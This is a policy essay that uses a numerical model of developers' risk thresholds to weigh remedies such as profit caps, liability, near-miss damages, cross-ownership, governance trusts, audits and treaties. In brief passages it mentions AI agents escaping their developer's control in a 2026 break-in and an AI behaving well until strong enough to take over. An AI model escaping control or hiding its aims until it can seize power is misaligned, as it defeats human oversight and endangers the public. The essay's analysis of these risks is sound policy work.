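When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, its rivals were still free to train theirs. Restraining one developer makes the public safer only if nobody else takes the same step, so a remedy has to affect the developer with the highest threshold. In the invented example, that is Developer C, which stands to gain 20 or lose 80 and has a threshold of 20 percent.

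Cutting C's gain from 20 to 5 lowers its threshold to 5.9 percent. Raising its loss from 80 to 380 lowers it to 5 percent. Either change would stop C from taking a step with a 10 percent risk, but wouldn't prevent a step with a 4 percent risk, because B would take it too. Once C's threshold has fallen to B's 5 percent, further measures aimed only at C don't lower the highest threshold.

The two changes have very different effects in a race. The last column of the table assumes that a rival is 90 percent likely to take the step if C refrains, and that C would gain nothing from the rival's success.

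| Measure | C's threshold with no rivals | With an eager rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 71% |
| Cut C's gain from 20 to 5 | 5.9% | 38% |
| Pay C 10 for refraining | 10% | 36% |
| Make C pay 300 in damages if it causes a catastrophe | 5% | 6.1% |

C would probably suffer its original loss of 80 even if it refrained, because the rival might cause the same catastrophe. But C would pay the damages only if it caused the catastrophe itself, so the damages deter it almost as well in a race as they do without one. This assumes that C could pay 300 and that someone would survive to collect it.

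### Agreements among the cautious

Suppose A and B sign an agreement never to accept a risk above 1 percent. C does not sign and keeps its threshold of 20 percent, so a step with a 10 percent risk still goes ahead.

The agreement might still lower C's threshold. If C thought there was an even chance that someone else would take the step, its threshold would be 33 percent. A promise by A and B not to take the step, if C believed it, would bring the threshold back to 20 percent, but no lower. The threshold could even end up above 20 percent, because C would have the market to itself. If that raised C's gain from 20 to 25, its threshold would be 24 percent.

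Voluntary agreements tend to have this weakness, since the developers most willing to sign are usually those that give up the least.

### Reducing the gain from success

A profit cap limits how much investors can earn. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

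A cap reduces only the prizes that exceed it. If success were equally likely to bring C 10 or 30, a cap of 12 would lower C's average gain from 20 to 11 and its threshold to 12 percent, while a cap of 30 would change nothing. OpenAI's cap was so high that a $10 million investment would have reached it only after making $1 billion.

OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. A company can rarely keep a cap that its rivals don't have, because investors can buy uncapped shares elsewhere. A cap would be easier to keep if a law imposed it on all developers.

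*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so the clause would affect a decision today only if the people making it expected to become vastly richer. No leading developer has publicly signed such a clause.

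The effect of making the winner share the prize depends heavily on who receives the share. In the earlier example based on Tan's model, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each player races if the prize is above 11. If the winner had to give half the prize to the public, players would race only if the prize were above 22. If the winner had to give half to its rival, neither would have a reason to race, however large the prize.

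The split has to be nearly equal, though. If the loser received 40 percent, players would still race for any prize above 56, even though the winner would expect to lose by deploying unless the prize was above 200. On these figures, the loser must receive about 48 percent for players to stop deploying at an expected loss.

Charitable pledges reduce a founder's gain only to the extent that the founder would rather keep the money than give it away. If C's founder pledged 80 percent but valued each donated dollar half as much as a dollar kept, C's gain would fall from 20 to 12 and its threshold would fall to 13 percent. Anthropic's founders can also revoke their pledges, so the pledges should count only once the founders have transferred the shares.

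None of these measures affects a developer's wish to be first or in charge. If half of C's gain came from being the developer that built the technology, its threshold would be 11 percent even after it had given up all of its financial gain.

### Making the developer pay for more of the harm

Under present law, victims bear much of the loss from a disaster. Trout argues for strict liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers, and limited, so the developer's total liability would be capped.

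The ceiling on damages determines whether the rule would stop C. At a 10 percent risk, C refrains only if its total loss is at least 180, which requires at least 100 in damages. A ceiling of 50 would lower its threshold only to 13 percent, so C would still proceed at 10 percent. C could also avoid the damages by moving the work to a subsidiary with few assets or to a country with weaker law. A sudden interest in either would be a sign that the rule was failing.

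*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons from other industries, including the idea from cybersecurity that developers should have a continuing duty to monitor and repair their systems. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download could hardly meet this duty, because it cannot repair other people's copies.

If C could not pay for everything, its competitors might have to pay the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses spreading the unpaid part of a catastrophic claim across the industry. Suppose C could pay only 100 of the 300 in damages, and A and B had to pay 100 each. The victims would receive the full amount, but C's threshold would be 10 percent instead of 5. If C took a step with a 10 percent risk, A and B would each expect to lose another 10, which would give them a strong reason to stop C.

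A and B would also need a way to stop C. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers insure each other through a nonprofit that they own jointly, as American nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If the law required every developer to have such insurance, A and B could stop C by refusing to cover it. Otherwise, C would do without it. A and B might also refuse coverage in order to get rid of a competitor.

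Catastrophe bonds could supply more money. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The interest would affect C's decision only if it rose when C took the risky step.

### Punishing near misses

Damages cannot deter a company from causing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes collecting some of the money before any catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. He would put part of this money into a fund for AI safety.

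Suppose C could not pay an extra 300 after a catastrophe, but near misses were five times as likely as catastrophes. Damages of 60 for each near miss would have the same expected cost to C as the extra 300 for a catastrophe. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, C would have a 50 percent chance of paying 60 instead of a 10 percent chance of paying 300, and the expected cost of each is 30.

American courts might not award that much. In 2003, the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the harm. A near miss that did harm of 2 would usually lead to punitive damages of less than 20, which is a third of what C would need to face.

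Weil also describes two limits of liability. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he says that liability can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones tend to accompany them. If an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, courts would have no earlier harm to punish. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that if a company's advance makes its rivals hurry, a court could not sensibly hold that company responsible for what the rivals then do.

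The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of incident Weil has in mind, since the harm was limited but AI agents had escaped their developer's control. OpenAI's report on it helped others understand the danger. But a company that expected to pay 60 for every near miss would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the proposal would need mandatory reporting and heavy penalties for concealment. Scholars also disagree about how the proposal would affect insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that some want to limit or ban punitive damages, partly so that insurers can concentrate on technical rather than legal risks.

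### Deferred and recoverable pay

Suppose C's owners could avoid 30 of their loss of 80 by selling their shares before the harm appeared. Their threshold would rise to 29 percent, and a rule that made them hold the shares for several years would bring it back to 20 percent. Deferral only restores a loss that people would otherwise escape.

A company can also reclaim pay. Nasdaq's rules require listed companies, now including Anthropic, to recover executives' bonuses based on incorrect accounts. No similar rule applies to safety failures. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years from senior staff who had behaved badly.

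Boards sometimes use these powers. After Wells Fargo employees opened large numbers of fake accounts, the bank's board took back or canceled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay. But the board acted after a public scandal. A board that is friendly with the founders might never act, and a leader without equity, like Altman, would have little to return. A company could also use this power to threaten staff who criticize it, so the grounds for recovering pay should be narrow.

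### Owning shares in a rival

A developer that owns shares in a rival has less reason to race it. If C has a 50 percent chance of taking the step, shares that paid 2 to B if C succeeded would lower B's threshold from 9.5 to 7.8 percent. C's success is worth 20, so B would need to own a tenth of C to receive that much.

Alphabet has a holding of roughly this size. It owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth between 3.6 and 4 percent of Alphabet's market value just before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. A holding of 13.7 percent in C would lower B's threshold to 7.1 percent. The effect on Google is probably smaller, because Anthropic's success may take customers and advertising income from it. If Anthropic's value rose by $100 billion, Alphabet would gain $13.7 billion from its shares, but it would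 be worse off overall if its own businesses lost more than that.

Alphabet's shares in Anthropic make Google less keen to beat Anthropic, but do not make Anthropic less keen to beat Google. The shares carry no votes, but the effect on Google does not depend on its having any influence over Anthropic.

More importantly, shares in rivals could not stop C from taking a step with a 10 percent risk, because they can remove only the part of C's threshold that comes from racing, which leaves a threshold of 20 percent.

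The main objection is that companies also have less reason to cut prices or improve their products when they profit from each other's success. American law forbids buying shares in a competitor if the purchase may substantially reduce competition, with an exception for purely passive investments. In November 2024, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its Anthropic shares, but dropped the proposal the following March. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 not to open a full investigation into Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic because it did not think Alphabet had gained material influence over the company.

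Those cases were about control, and Alphabet has connections with Anthropic besides its shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* notes that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop competing models. A regulator that allowed larger holdings for the sake of safety would have to accept that prices would probably be higher.

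### Paying C to refrain

A and B could also offer C money to give up the step. The units in this example are now money. At a shared risk of 10 percent, C expects to gain 10 from the step, so it would want at least 10 to give it up. A would avoid an expected loss of 9.8, and B would avoid 9.5. Together they would save 19.3, which is more than the 10 C would need, so a deal could benefit all three. If A and B each paid 6, C would be better off by 2, A by 3.8 and B by 3.5.

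However, neither A nor B would save enough to pay C the full 10 on its own, and each would rather the other paid most of it. A may offer 1 and hope B will pay the other 9. If B does the same, C is offered only 2 and goes ahead.

Ecuador tried something similar in 2007, when it offered to leave oil under part of the Yasuní rainforest if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. Many governments praised the idea. By 2013, Ecuador had received only about $13 million, and it decided to drill.

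A deal with C would also attract imitators. If Developer D had the same stakes as C and both could expect the full gain, each would want a payment of 10, and the total of 20 would be more than A and B would save. C would have a reason to exaggerate its gain, and could return for another payment before the next step. A and B would also need to make sure C was not doing the work in secret.

The deal might also be illegal. Makers of branded drugs have paid competitors to delay cheaper versions, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate antitrust law. AI developers might need a specific exemption. A government could avoid this problem by paying C itself, which would also share the cost among everyone who benefits.

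### OpenAI's nonprofit directors

All the measures so far change what C stands to gain or lose. Another approach is to give the decision to people who have little to gain. If a body with society's threshold of 1 percent could veto the step, C's own threshold would no longer matter.

OpenAI was the best-known attempt. Its nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. But when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft and venture capitalists helped staff force his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

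*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on this kind of failure. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors decided not to renew a license, in order to stop sales in Israeli settlements. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, and it later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and the directors most worried about safety left.

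Fried and Reiter count three companies that have tried such an arrangement, so the evidence is thin. OpenAI's directors also explained their decision badly, and better prepared directors might have kept more staff on their side. Still, both cases suggest that directors can impose only the costs that owners and staff will tolerate.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. These powers are weaker than they look because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It may use the money well, but its charitable work now depends on OpenAI's success, so it has a financial interest in the company it oversees.

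Fried expects that if the arrangement made a stock market listing difficult, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who approved it to change it. Such a request would be an early sign of failure, as would a risky release followed by the resignation of the safety committee's members.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to separate the decision from the money more carefully. In 2023, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares let its trustees elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the Trust's shares carry no right to profits.

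The founders' 50.1 percent vote decides almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to cast it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven could presumably decide. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so those with the most valuable stakes are also best placed to defeat its disinterested trustees.

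Before the listing, Fried praised a similar provision that let a large majority of investors end the Trust, calling it a useful check because trustees who fear removal will not go too far. That makes sense for investors, but the check is a weakness if the aim is to lower the highest threshold, because the trustees can resist only steps that the founders and staff do not strongly want. Trustees with no such check might last no longer than OpenAI's directors did, so it may be impossible to avoid this trade-off entirely.

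The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI safety. thezvi similarly thinks the Trust looks well suited to running a company but not to AI safety. Even people with no stake can approve a dangerous step if they rely on management to tell them how dangerous it is.

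There is no public case of the Trust stopping something the founders wanted to do. The November delay does not count, because Amodei supported it. If the trustees refused something and the founders gave way, that would be the first real evidence that the arrangement works.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

An accurate audit, like pooling information, can correct a mistaken estimate of the risk but does not change anyone's stakes. It can stop C only if the results go to someone who can act on them, such as a regulator with a veto, an insurer that sets the premium or a court.

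Auditors can also have a stake, since a company that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These firms often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

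The same changes would be easy to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators. But estimating whether a model might escape control is far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and only a few organizations have the skill to attempt it. The factories also faced a regulator that could close them down. Without one, more truthful reports might have had little effect.

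### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 relies heavily on auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

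The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common method of testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no fine and lose no license. The accord therefore barely changes what a company stands to gain or lose, apart from possible embarrassment.

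Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer took part. If C did not sign, the accord does not change the highest threshold. Even if C signed, it can proceed after an unfavorable audit.

The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the second date. A missed deadline would be an obvious failure. It would be more serious if a company met every deadline, received a bad report and released the model anyway, but outsiders might never find out, because the published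 terms don't require companies to publish the audits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53 percent overall but only 17 percent for protecting models from theft, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but we would expect this pattern if they mainly kept the promises that cost them little.

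The new accord could have more effect later if Congress turns its terms into law or a court treats them as evidence of what a careful developer does. A company that ignored the terms would then be easier to sue, which would raise its loss.

### Licenses and treaties

A law that required a license to train any model above a certain size would bind cautious and reckless developers alike. The United States has no such law. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

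C could try to avoid needing a license by training abroad, or by finding a method that needed less computing power than the legal limit. A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator that never refused an application, or whose staff regularly left for jobs with equity at the companies they had supervised, would deserve suspicion.

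If C is in another country, only an international agreement can constrain it. Treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. A large data center is harder to hide than a laboratory, but a country could hide the purpose of the work inside it just as easily.

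The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, was far more successful, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a common fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Governments had an easier task than they would have with AI, because industry could replace the chemicals at moderate cost.

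Combining payments with penalties could still help. A and B found it hard to raise the 10 units that C wanted. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 5 on C for taking the step, a payment of 5 would make C indifferent between proceeding and refraining at a 10 percent risk. Either A or B could then afford to pay C even if the other refused to contribute.
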